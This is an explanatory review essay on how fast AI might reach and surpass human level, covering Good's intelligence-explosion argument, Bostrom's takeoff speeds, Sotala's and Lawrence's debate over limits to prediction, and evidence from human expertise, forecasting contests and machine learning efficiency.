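# How feasible is rapid AI development? The arguments and evidence of experts

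## What rapid AI development means and who has argued about it

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds computer systems to do work that takes intelligence when people do it, such as translating a contract, writing software or proving a theorem. Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about how quickly such systems could match skilled people in every kind of work, and how quickly they could then surpass them. Some expect both within a few years, while others expect it to take many decades. The answer matters because laws, safety tests and treaties take years to prepare.

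*Human-level AI* means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *Superintelligence* means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual fields. Some writers prefer a term based on effects, *transformative AI*, which means AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Such AI could still be worse than people at many things.

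### Arriving soon and climbing fast

"Rapid AI development" can refer to two claims. The first is that human-level AI will arrive soon. A *timeline* is an estimate of when AI will reach a given level, so people who make this claim have short timelines. The second is that AI will go quickly from roughly human level to superintelligence. People call this transition the *takeoff* and describe it as fast or slow depending on how long it takes.

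A person can hold either claim without the other. An engineer might have a short timeline but expect a slow takeoff, because she thinks human-level AI will arrive in three years but every improvement after that will need larger data centres and long experiments. Her colleague might have a long timeline but expect a fast takeoff. He thinks the field lacks one key idea and may not find it before 2090, but that computers will be so plentiful by then that the first machine to use the idea will surpass every human within a week.

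The claims do share a mechanism, which starts with how developers make AI. They *train* it by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside an artificial neural network, a little at a time, until the network's outputs match examples or score well on tasks. This uses *compute*, the computing power used to train AI, run it, or do research experiments. AI gets better when developers add compute or data, or when they find better software, meaning methods that get more ability out of the same chips. For most of the field's history, people did all the work of finding those methods.

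*Automation of AI research* means that AI systems take over tasks that human AI researchers and engineers used to do. If this automation sharply accelerates AI progress, the result is an *intelligence explosion*. A *software intelligence explosion* is one driven by better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. The narrower term is useful because better software can be copied in minutes, without waiting years for a new chip factory. Automation that begins before AI reaches human level can also shorten the time it takes to get there, which is one reason writers often conflate the claim that human-level AI will arrive soon with the claim that an intelligence explosion will occur.

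### Good's feedback argument

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. The argument that Good (1964), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put forward (the paper appeared in print in 1965) has three steps:

1. Suppose that people build an "ultraintelligent" machine, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
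2. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine can design better machines than people can.
3. Those machines can design better ones again, and human intelligence falls far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

The second step is close to true by definition, but the third is questionable. Better designers produce faster progress only if the difficulty of finding improvements doesn't grow even faster. Good wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and he gave no rate for it. Economists now express the balance as the *returns to research effort*, or r, which is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when cumulative research effort doubles.

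Good's loop also begins with a machine that is already superintelligent, so it doesn't cover the rise from human level, which people now call takeoff. He offered only a guess about that rise. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, doubling the cost would "fairly probably" yield an ultraintelligent one, but he gave no calculation to support this.

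Good had a short timeline as well. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. That forecast failed, and the failure counts against his timeline without touching the feedback argument. (He did better on design. He expected a very large artificial neural network with a high command of language, which is a fair description of today's leading systems, although he also thought that miniature radio transmitters might connect its neurons.)

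### How long a takeoff might last

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished AI takeoffs by how long they last. According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Governments could try a policy and replace it if it failed during a slow takeoff, but in a fast one they would have to rely on preparations already in place.

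Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one. He treated the speed of improvement as the effort put into improving a system divided by the difficulty of improving it. He argued that effort should rise around human level, because success attracts money, and rise much more after the *crossover*, his term for the point at which the AI does most of the work of improving itself. Difficulty might fall at the same time, because a project could buy far more hardware or its AI could quickly read the whole internet.

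*Superintelligence 6* breaks this case into ten steps and finds it unconvincing. The most contested step is from a human-level system to the crossover, and an example about Google shows why. If Google makes its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spend perhaps 0.5% of their working hours searching the web, the company saves about 0.05% of its working time. This feedback is real but far too small to notice. A project's improvements compound only if it supplies a large share of its own inputs, and most projects get nearly everything they use from the rest of the world.

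A commenter in the same discussion disputes the supposed fall in difficulty, asking why a human-level AI that could read the internet at great speed would not have done so already, on its way to human level. Later practice supports this objection, since developers train language models on vast amounts of internet text from the outset, leaving no such reserve of unread material for the first human-level system. The objection does not weaken the part of Bostrom's case that rests on AI doing the research.

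The meaning of terms such as "slow takeoff" has shifted since 2014. An AI safety textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, describes a slow takeoff in which economic output might grow by 10 to 30% a year before accelerating further. The world economy has grown by roughly 3% a year in recent decades, and at 30% it would double in under three years. Many people who say "slow takeoff" therefore expect faster change than any in economic history. Because one person may call an eighteen-month takeoff slow and another may call it fast, it is safer to ask for a numerical estimate than to rely on the label.

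### Two institutes

Much of the early writing on these questions came from two small nonprofits. Neither began as a forecasting body.

The Foundational Research Institute dates from 2013. Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft engineer who writes on ethics and animal welfare, says in *Brian Tomasik*, a biographical page on his website, that he helped start it. Gloor's *Our Mission* gives its purpose as working out how best to reduce the suffering of sentient beings in the long-term future. It concentrated on smarter-than-human AI because its staff believed that no other technology could have such large and lasting effects. Its publications include Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), on what human expertise implies about the room for improvement beyond human ability. Because the institute looks for the worst outcomes, it has reason to study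 a fast takeoff as long as nobody can rule one out, even if nobody has shown that one is likely.

In March 2020 the institute renamed itself the Center on Long-Term Risk. It said the old name was "confusing and grandiose" for such a small group, and that British law protects the word "institute" (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). It is separate from the Forecasting Research Institute, which shares its old initials and also publishes on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute builds on the work of the psychologist Philip Tetlock and convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters (Forecasting Research Institute, *About FRI*).

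The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, began with nearly the opposite of its present aim. By MIRI's own account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* quotes the mission from the institute's tax filings: "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute planned to build more or less the machine Good had described. Within three years Yudkowsky had come to think that getting such a machine to share human values would be a problem, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem, which the field now calls *alignment*. It took its current name in 2013. Today it wants AI development to stop until someone has solved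 alignment, and it regards human extinction as the default outcome if development continues without a solution.

MIRI's staff explained their views in question-and-answer sessions with the public, and Yudkowsky defended his at length in a 2008 blog debate with the economist Robin Hanson, which MIRI republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is slang for a very sudden takeoff.) MIRI's history shows that views on the two claims can change separately. Yudkowsky was already arguing for a fast takeoff in 2008, but MIRI reports that trends in AI funding and progress made its leaders more concerned in 2017 that smarter-than-human AI might arrive relatively soon.

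### The main positions

People who expect AI to be both fast and soon think that human-level AI is at most years away and that superintelligence will follow within months or less. They rely on Good's loop and on the argument that people can copy, speed up and edit a program in ways they can't with a brain. They see no particular reason for AI to pause at human level. MIRI is the best-known institution with this view.

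OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has been the most prominent advocate of AGI that arrives soon but gradually. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI statement, set out a two-by-two grid of short or long timelines and slow or fast takeoffs, and reported that many of the company's staff thought a short timeline with a slow takeoff was the safest combination. OpenAI wanted to release weaker systems first and learn from them, which works only if takeoff is gradual. Calling this combination the safest does not mean it is the most likely, but The Decoder, a technology news site, later reported that OpenAI had also stopped expecting AGI to come as one dramatic breakthrough and had begun to describe it as a series of steady improvements.

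The slow camp is less unified. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay written against Bostrom's book, dismisses a takeoff of days or hours as "simply absurd" because scientific and engineering projects take longer than that. This is a good argument against the fastest scenarios, but it is weak against a takeoff of a year. According to *Superintelligence 6*, the writer Kevin Kelly argues that faster thought would soon have to wait for slower processes, which would stretch out a takeoff of any length. Hanson is harder to place because he mainly disputes that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world, which concerns who would take off more than how long it would take.

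### What kinds of evidence there are

Nobody has observed a takeoff from human level to superintelligence, so all evidence about its speed is indirect to some degree. Timelines are easier to study because researchers can measure what AI does now and how quickly that changes. One common measure is an AI system's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

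| Kind of evidence | Bearing on when human-level AI arrives | Bearing on the speed of takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Human expertise and learning | Slight | Indirect: how much room lies above human skill, and how much slow practice a skill needs |
| Public statements by researchers | As good as the reasons given | As good as the reasons given |
| Evolution and past technologies | Loose analogy | Loose analogy, since no earlier technology did its own research |
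| Economic models | Slight, unless the modeller supplies a starting date | Addresses the question squarely, but the answer depends on uncertain inputs such as r |
| Limits on compute, data and ideas | Direct | Direct, if the same limits still hold after human level |
| Measured trends in ability | Direct | Indirect: people did much of the research behind the trend |
| Experiments on AI doing AI research | Fairly direct for research skills | Fairly direct: they test one link in the feedback loop |
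| Observation inside AI companies | Fairly direct | The closest available, since the loop would start there |
| Surveys and forecasts | Opinion, which later events can score | Opinion that nobody can score yet |

Experiments and company records are the most relevant evidence on takeoff, but they usually measure a *research speed-up*, which is how much faster researchers work with AI help. The resulting speed-up in AI progress can be much smaller. Suppose a project takes four weeks, one to write the code and three to run the experiment. An AI system that doubles the speed of coding shortens the project to three and a half weeks, which makes it about 14% faster.

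## Evidence from human expertise on how far AI could surpass people

An AI takeoff is possible only if there is room to improve on human ability. If the best people already make nearly the best decisions that their information allows, a more intelligent machine would mostly reach the same decisions sooner. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that useful intelligence has a limit, and Sotala's paper for the Foundational Research Institute is largely a reply to him.

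### Why prediction runs out

Lawrence argued in 2016, in a discussion of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that Sotala quotes at length, that more computing power improves predictions only up to a point. To choose well, an agent has to predict where each option leads, and this gets harder the further ahead it looks, for two reasons. First, the number of possible futures multiplies at every step. If each day can go ten ways that matter, a week has ten million possible histories and a fortnight has a hundred trillion. Nobody can simulate them all, so every forecaster has to simplify. Second, the simplifications and the measurements are slightly wrong, and these errors grow until they swamp the forecast. Past that point, Lawrence writes, "Further computational power doesn't help you". Anderson made a similar argument in the 2010 article *Problem Solved: Unfriendly AI*.

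A made-up example shows how quickly the returns fall. Suppose the errors in a weather forecast double every two days. A forecaster who halves her initial error can then forecast two days further ahead with the same accuracy. To forecast ten days further ahead, she has to cut the initial error to 1/32 of its original size, and to forecast twenty days further, to about 1/1,000.

Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but replies that their existence does not show how close people are to them or how long AI would take to surpass people. Lawrence's argument rules out a machine that foresees everything. It would rule out superintelligence only if skilled people were already near the limit, and the passage Sotala quotes does not argue that they are.

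In the revised version of his paper, Sotala treats intelligence as skill at prediction. He starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who summarized 70 definitions of intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He then asks how much better than people AI could become at learning from little data which actions serve its goals. Treating intelligence as prediction favors Lawrence because it makes any limit on prediction a limit on intelligence, so Sotala can't reply that a superintelligence would excel at something else.

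### What experts know

AI research had no precise theory of how a system acquires abilities, so Sotala turned to the psychology of expertise. The psychologists Gary Klein and Anders Ericsson, who studied skilled people at work, explain expertise through *mental representations*, structures in the mind that let someone recognise a situation and know what usually follows. Novices weigh their options one by one, often badly, because they don't know which details matter. An experienced firefighter looks at a garage fire and knows at once what to aim for, what to watch and what should happen next. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision-making.

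One of Klein's cases involves a lieutenant whose crew sprayed water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was too hot for a small fire, but a fire that hot should have been louder. He ordered everyone out without knowing why, and the floor collapsed as soon as they had left. The fire was burning in a basement he didn't know about. The lieutenant attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, but Klein argues that the scene didn't fit a pattern he had learned from other kitchen fires.

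People build such patterns through practice, but only if they find out how each attempt went. In 1992 the psychologist James Shanteau listed weather forecasters, test pilots, chess masters, livestock judges and mathematicians among the occupations whose experienced members perform well. He listed clinical psychologists, court judges, parole officers, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those whose experienced members perform badly. Weather forecasters face the same task every day and soon learn whether they were right, while intelligence analysts get a different kind of question each time and may never learn the answer.

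Feedback helps people only if the field has patterns they can learn. Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist better known for documenting the errors of experts, agreed in 2009 that people can trust expert intuition only in "high-validity" fields, where observable cues have a stable relationship to what happens next. They rated the validity of firefighting and medicine as fairly high, but saw practically none in predictions of single stock prices or long-term politics. Tetlock had found that experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political prediction, which Kahneman and Klein concluded is "simply impossible". They argue that if the three fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the twentieth century would have gone very differently, but nobody could have worked out how.

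Tetlock's data don't establish that conclusion. When experts and amateurs fail equally, neither group has found usable cues, but such cues may still exist. Sotala's counterexample is weather forecasting, which had almost no objective cues and relied on guesswork until meteorologists developed a theory that identified what to measure. He suggests that individual behaviour could become more predictable in the same way, since researchers had already used people's Facebook "likes" to draw personality profiles that were slightly more accurate than their friends' judgements. The example of the fertilised eggs is harder to answer, because the obstacle is missing information, which a better theory would not supply. Most real questions probably involve both problems, and the record of human failure can't show how much each contributes.

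### Three causes and six steps

When no stored pattern fits, an expert runs a *mental simulation*, stepping through how events might unfold. Klein found that these simulations tend to contain at most about three causal factors and six transitions between states. He suspects the limit comes from working memory, the small amount a person can hold in mind at once.

His example is a professor who forecast Poland's change from socialism to a market economy using inflation, unemployment and the exchange rate. He expected unemployment to start rising after about six months, from under 1% to perhaps 10%. His forecast was fairly accurate, though unemployment rose more slowly than he expected because the government closed fewer unproductive plants than it had promised. Less sophisticated experts named only two factors, built no simulation and mostly based their forecasts on their politics.

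Sotala thinks AI could do much better. Engineers already run computer models with thousands or tens of thousands of variables. An AI system could also write down its model, notice that it had ignored the government's caution, and add that as a fourth factor next time. It could follow several lines of inquiry at once, with a main process to combine the findings. Bill Flack, a skilled amateur forecaster, had to follow them one at a time when he estimated how likely tests on Yasser Arafat's remains were to find polonium. He first read up on whether polonium would still be detectable after so many years. Then he listed the ways it could have got there, each of which made a positive test more likely: Israel or Palestinian enemies might have poisoned Arafat, or somebody might have planted the polonium after his death.

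This argument has two weaknesses. First, the limit of three factors applies to an unaided brain, but serious forecasters also have colleagues, paper and computers. Second, weather services run simulations far beyond anyone's working memory, and their forecasts still lose most of their accuracy after about two weeks, much as Lawrence would expect. Sotala's answer, which seems right as a description of 2016, is that the large models of the time couldn't flexibly combine many different kinds of knowledge, whereas human forecasters who can do so end up with a feeling they can't inspect. He quotes one who weighed three considerations about Saudi oil policy and concluded, "Feels no-ish, 80%".

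The other weakness is that one part of his argument weakens another. He uses the Polish professor to show that a good forecast needn't include an exponentially growing number of variables, which is a fair reply to Lawrence on complexity. But if three well-chosen variables are enough, the ability to hold ten thousand is a smaller advantage than it sounds. Most of the benefit would have to come from knowing which variables to choose.

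### The superforecasters

Sotala's best numbers come from the Good Judgment Project, in which Tetlock and his colleagues had volunteers assign probabilities to events such as a North Korean missile launch or Greece's exit from the European Union. They called the top performers *superforecasters*, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects.

The project measured accuracy with the *Brier score*, for which lower is better. In the version Sotala uses, a yes-or-no forecast scores twice the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 2 × 0.2² = 0.08 if the event happens and 2 × 0.8² = 1.28 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.5, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 2.

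In the first year the superforecasters averaged 0.25 and the other participants 0.37. Someone who always puts 85% on one answer and is right 85% of the time would score about 0.25, and someone who does the same at 75% would score about 0.37. The project chose its superforecasters for their first-year results, so some of the first-year gap is luck, but they did even better in the second year, averaging 0.07.

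The drop from 0.25 to 0.07 doesn't measure their improvement, because a Brier score also depends on which questions come up and how they turn out. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives superforecasters an average score of 0.086 on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket, assuming that the Democrat won an undecided seat in Alaska. If she lost, the superforecasters' average would rise to 0.108, so the result of one race could change their score by more than their lead over the market.

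The finding that bears most directly on Lawrence is that superforecasters were more accurate when forecasting 300 days ahead than other participants were at 100 days. Some superforecasters spent only a few hours a day on a long list of questions, so Sotala infers that they can't have considered vastly more factors than everyone else. He takes this as a sign that modestly better methods can greatly improve foresight.

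The forecasting result is weaker evidence for Sotala's optimism than he suggests. If forecasting errors double every 100 days, a forecaster who starts with a quarter of the usual error can look 200 days further ahead with the same accuracy. A careful amateur could plausibly achieve that advantage over a careless one, and gaining another 200 days would require another fourfold reduction in error. The result therefore fits Lawrence's exponential as well as it fits Sotala's optimism. Tetlock himself says that accuracy on geopolitical questions is reasonable up to a year or so ahead and falls towards chance at three to five years.

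The data show that neither ordinary forecasters nor individuals in general were near the limit of accuracy. Forecasters who shared information in teams beat individuals with comparable training by 0.05 to 0.10 Brier points in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. Rounding the superforecasters' probabilities to the nearest 5% made them less accurate, so even small distinctions carried information. But all of these comparisons are between people. They show how far the average person falls short of the best, but not how much further a better forecaster could go. The popular claim that superforecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secrets by about 30% has the same limitation, and it rests on a newspaper writer's unnamed source. In his revised paper, Sotala concedes that the size of AI's predictive edge over people "is unclear".

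He also argues that an agent could outperform others without forecasting far ahead. Good chess players can't plan a whole game from the first move, but they win by responding better as the game develops. Superforecasters have shown no ability to foresee an event like the attacks of 11 September 2001, but Tetlock thinks they could forecast the consequences once it had happened. Kahneman and Klein class poker and warfare as uncertain fields in which the best moves still reliably raise the chance of success. Small advantages add up in such fields. A gambler who wins 55% of even bets has only a slight advantage on each one, but she is almost certain to be ahead after 1,000. Even if Lawrence is right about the ceiling, an agent slightly nearer to it could still beat everyone else consistently.

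### AI enters the contests

When Sotala wrote, no AI system could compete with good human forecasters. Several now can, which lets us test his claim that AI could improve on good forecasters.

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a regular Metaculus Cup. It is the site's most popular tournament for people, and bots may enter but can't win prizes, as the organisers explain in *Announcing Metaculus Summer 2026 FutureEval Bot Tournament*. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a bot that used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came 37th of 551 in the summer 2025 cup. On 20 August 2026 bots held first, fourth and fifth place in that summer's cup, on a leaderboard that de Neufville (2026) reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. AI systems took the top two places in September, and no AI had won the cup before, AFP reported in October in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*. De Neufville,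 who had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, changed his mind. (He now works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not a disinterested convert.)

Success in the cup takes stamina as well as judgement, which helps bots because they don't get bored. The bot that came 37th in 2025 was also 37th among the 51 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it had answered that many too.

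A fairer comparison puts both sides on the same questions. Metaculus hand-picks professional forecasters to answer some of the questions in its bot tournaments, according to its *FutureEval*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. The figures below are the bot team's average points per question against the professionals, so zero would mean equal skill.

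| Season | Bot team against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals won clearly in three of the first four seasons. The summer 2026 result was a statistical tie. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. Individual professionals still have an advantage, since four of the ten outscored every bot, but professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

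ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters, has produced similar results. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on prediction-platform questions, which often need judgement about one-off events. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on an extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

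Cassi's method looks much like Sotala's sketch of parallel inquiry. The system breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for recent information on each, and collects forecasts from several models before another model weighs the reasoning and gives a final probability. Sotala deserves credit for anticipating this approach. But he claimed that AI could improve substantially on people, and parity with them falls short of that.

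The rough parity between bots and the best human forecasters does not yet favour either man's view. If noise limited accuracy to just above the level of the best humans, bots would reach about that level and stop improving. But a steadily improving bot would also pass through the human level if the limit were far higher, and for a season or two its results would look the same. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance, so it doesn't show whether they have levelled off. Even a long plateau could have a cause other than noise, since the bots learn largely from human writing and read the same news as human forecasters.

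The score can't show where the ceiling is either. The blogger Scott Alexander points out in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that a perfect record is unimpressive if the questions are about whether the sun will rise, so a forecaster's skill only has meaning relative to other forecasters. A test at longer range would be more informative, since Wilson's questions ran from May to August 2026, a range at which people already forecast fairly well. If AI could forecast three years ahead as accurately as superforecasters forecast one year ahead, human limitations would partly explain why accuracy falls towards chance at three to five years. Lawrence's case would look far better if much stronger systems still failed at that range.

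The contests also leave out the kind of forecast people most need when making decisions. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least as good as top humans on traditional questions, such as whether the Democrats will win an election. The remaining challenges start with conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. Lawrence's argument is about decisions, and anyone choosing between two actions is asking a conditional question about each.

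### Superhuman mathematics

Sotala was more specific about mathematics because he saw it as a way to improve everything else. Larger simulations need more hardware or better software, and he thought AI might improve software mostly through theoretical work. In his view, much of mathematical skill consists of knowing methods and results and having a sense of which to try. The theorem-proving programs of 2016 could often identify valid steps but not the ones worth taking. He suggested that developers might supply this sense with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and reward, and that the combination "might eventually" be superhuman.

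Sotala gave no date, and it took about a decade. By August 2026, AI had solved enough important open problems that de Neufville no longer doubted that language models could produce insights near the frontier of human knowledge. Sotala was right on this point, although he did not foresee that language models would do it.

Mathematics presents one of Lawrence's two obstacles, complexity, but not the other, the growth of error. A proof of a hundred steps with ten plausible moves at each could go 10¹⁰⁰ ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No system searches them all, and one that recognises promising moves doesn't need to. So branching possibilities alone did not hold AI to the human level. Errors don't grow in mathematics because a valid step stays valid however many follow, and a program can check the finished proof, whereas someone forecasting a war has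 neither advantage.

AI research is the field that matters most for the speed of a takeoff, and it lies somewhere between the two. Researchers can't prove in advance that a new training method will work, and results from small experiments sometimes don't hold at larger scale. But they can try the method and often see the result within days, which is far better feedback than intelligence analysts get.

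## Evidence from human learning on how quickly AI could gain new skills

Quick feedback helps most when the learner can use it well. Two pupils can take the same lessons and finish the year with very different levels of skill. The second half of Sotala's paper covers why this happens and whether AI could learn much faster than the quicker pupil. If it could, a new system might go from novice to expert in a subject before anyone had time to react.

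### What holds human learners back

Psychologists don't agree on why some people learn faster, but Sotala finds that working memory and attention come up repeatedly. Children who play one instrument tend to learn a second one faster, partly because they read music without effort and can give their whole working memory to the new instrument. A piano teacher can also reduce the load on a pupil's working memory by having them practise the right hand alone and then the left. Attention matters most after a mistake. Some children play a piece badly the first time but make far fewer errors the second, because they remember where they went wrong. Slower learners either miss their errors or forget them before the next attempt. Child prodigies, who perform like adult professionals before adolescence, tend to have high IQs, exceptional working memories and close attention to detail.

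He infers that AI with a larger working memory could learn complicated skills whole, without practising one hand at a time. It could also study all its data the way chess players study grandmasters' games. The student predicts the next move, checks what the grandmaster played, and, if she was wrong, goes back to find what she missed. People can keep this up only for short periods, but a computer can do it all day.

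Sotala himself raises the main difficulty with this argument, which is that adding memory chips to a simulated human brain would not improve its working memory. People who score well on working memory tests may be better at separating relevant information from irrelevant, which depends on how the brain is organised. Engineers would have to discover how to build that ability. Sotala says only that theory and in-house experiments could plausibly be enough.

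His other argument is that biology limits human intelligence. The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head, and brain tissue uses a lot of energy. Signals travel slowly along neurons, larger brains spend a growing share of their volume on wiring, and the channels that carry electrical signals are unreliable. These limits are unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be, so it would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence for learning ran out at exactly the level biology allows. This is a good reason to doubt that humans have reached the point where more intelligence stops helping, but it doesn't show how far above us that point is. As he concedes, the benefits may have been shrinking all along while remaining large enough for evolution to favor greater intelligence.

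### Patents among the top 1%

To show that intelligence keeps paying off at the top of the human range, Sotala turns to the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth. Its researchers identified more than 5,000 exceptionally able young people between 1972 and 1997 and followed their careers. (Despite the name, many were stronger in language than in mathematics.) He gives these results for different levels of ability:

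| Outcome | General population | Bottom quarter of the top 1% | Top quarter of the top 1% | One in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate | about 1% | 20% | 32% | – |
| Tenure at a top-50 US university | – | 0.4% | 3% | – |
| At least one patent | 1% | 3.8% | 7.5% | 19% |

Among people in the top 1% of ability, those in the upper quarter earned patents about twice as often as those in the lower quarter. This counts against the popular idea that ability stops mattering once a person is clever enough.

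These results don't show how much intelligence contributed to the differences in patent and tenure rates. A high test score at thirteen can lead to special courses, a selective university and ambitious friends, all of which help someone get a patent. Candidates for tenure also compete for a fixed number of posts. The more able candidates may win most of them by a small margin, so a small gap in ability can produce a large gap in tenure rates.

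The figures also don't show whether the returns to intelligence are growing or shrinking. The one-in-10,000 group is 25 times rarer than the top quarter of the top 1% (one person in 400) and about 2.5 times as likely to hold a patent. This doesn't establish a falling return, because rarity only ranks people, and nobody knows how much more intelligence the rarer group has. IQ scores don't help, since test designers fit them to a bell curve and a point has no fixed size.

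No study of people can support extending the trend to AI, because everyone in the sample had a human brain and a human lifespan. Similarly, being taller helps basketball players across the whole human range of heights, but we can't infer from this how well a player four metres tall would do.

### Fewer years, many more games

Sotala's most direct comparison of machine and human learning is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's various versions for perhaps a year in total, while Lee had been a professional since 1995, after years of intense study. Sotala says that even a twentyfold advantage in learning speed could matter a great deal, especially in situations that are new to everyone.

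Later work made the gap in time much larger. In 2017 DeepMind reported that AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and saw no human games, trained for three days and then won all 100 games against the version that had played Lee. It played about 4.9 million games against itself in those three days, while a person who played ten games a day for twenty years would play 73,000. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned much faster than any person in calendar time, but it used more than sixty times as many games.

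Sotala's revised paper defines the question as how well AI could learn from *small* amounts of data. By that standard, the Go programs learn poorly, although they practise very fast. Sotala argues that AI could in future learn from less data as well as in less time, but AlphaGo is evidence only that it could learn in less time.

Language models are even further from learning as efficiently as people do. Alibaba reported in 2025 that it had trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A thirteen-year-old has heard or read something like 100 million words, so the models used a few hundred thousand times as much text. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because Qwen3 handles more than a hundred languages, while the child also learns from sight and touch and starts with a brain shaped by evolution. A trained model can also pick up a new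 task from a few examples in its instructions. Even so, developers got AI to match skilled people by using enormous amounts of data, which computers can process in parallel, rather than by building the kind of learner Sotala had in mind, which would need little data. Anything one copy of a model learns in training is also available to every other copy at once.

How fast AI gains a skill depends heavily on how easily developers can get practice material for it. They can easily generate unlimited games of Go, but few other subjects offer so much practice. *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, from the newsletter Understanding AI, makes this argument about chess. The rules of chess are simple and fully known, so better algorithms and more computing power always make for stronger play. Translating a document or running an organisation depends much more on knowledge.

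### Knowledge that requires contact with the world

*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2016) argues that a fast takeoff is unlikely because intelligence depends on knowledge as well as computing resources, and acquiring knowledge requires interacting with the world, which takes time. Hibbard doesn't expect a sudden jump in resources either, because only a few institutions will be able to afford the first human-level system, and the one that builds it will already use its computers fairly efficiently. He also notes that the brains of large and small mammals have about the same network diameter, which is roughly the number of links a signal crosses between one place and another. Larger brains need more connections per neuron to keep this diameter constant, so if AI resembles mammal brains, each added neuron will take more resources than the last.

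Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, gives the argument a mathematical form. He starts from Bostrom's ratio, in which the growth rate of intelligence, *I*, is effort, *O*, divided by resistance, *R*:

dI/dt = O / R

Suppose some of the effort, O, comes from the system itself, so that O = aI + b, where I is the system's intelligence. If resistance, R, stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. But if resistance also rises with intelligence, so that R = cI + d, the growth rate approaches a/c. With a = 2 and c = 1, the system eventually gains about two units of intelligence a year.

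To find out whether resistance does rise, Benthall looks at prediction. His ideal predictor uses Bayes' rule, P(H|D) = P(D|H)P(H)/P(D), which gives the probability of a hypothesis *H* after seeing data *D*. He finds four ways for it to improve:

- It can calculate the rule more accurately, but never better than perfectly.
- It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware.
- It could start from better prior beliefs, P(H), but without data it has no intelligent way to choose them.
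- It can get better data. He sets no ceiling on this, but the data have to come from outside.

Benthall concludes that a system can't improve its predictions very far just by rewriting itself. That seems right for a program cut off from the outside world. But his limits on accuracy and speed are less informative than they seem, because he doesn't estimate how far below them real systems are. Lawrence didn't estimate this for his limits on prediction either. The rule about prior beliefs is also weaker in practice, since developers routinely use old data to compare network designs, and AI could do so too. Benthall says the argument is not decisive. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Don't Fear the Reaper* points out that this makes "refuting", in the paper's subtitle, an exaggeration.

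James Fodor's *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* makes a different objection, which applies even if AI can read a library in an afternoon. It argues that the pace of a takeoff depends on the time between one version of an AI system and the next, more capable version. Reading quickly doesn't shorten that time unless it helps somebody find a better design. A commenter on the essay quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who makes a similar point. Christiano argues that a system in training often goes from useless to impressive within days, but that this is almost no evidence about takeoff speed, which depends on how much better the system ends up than the one before it.

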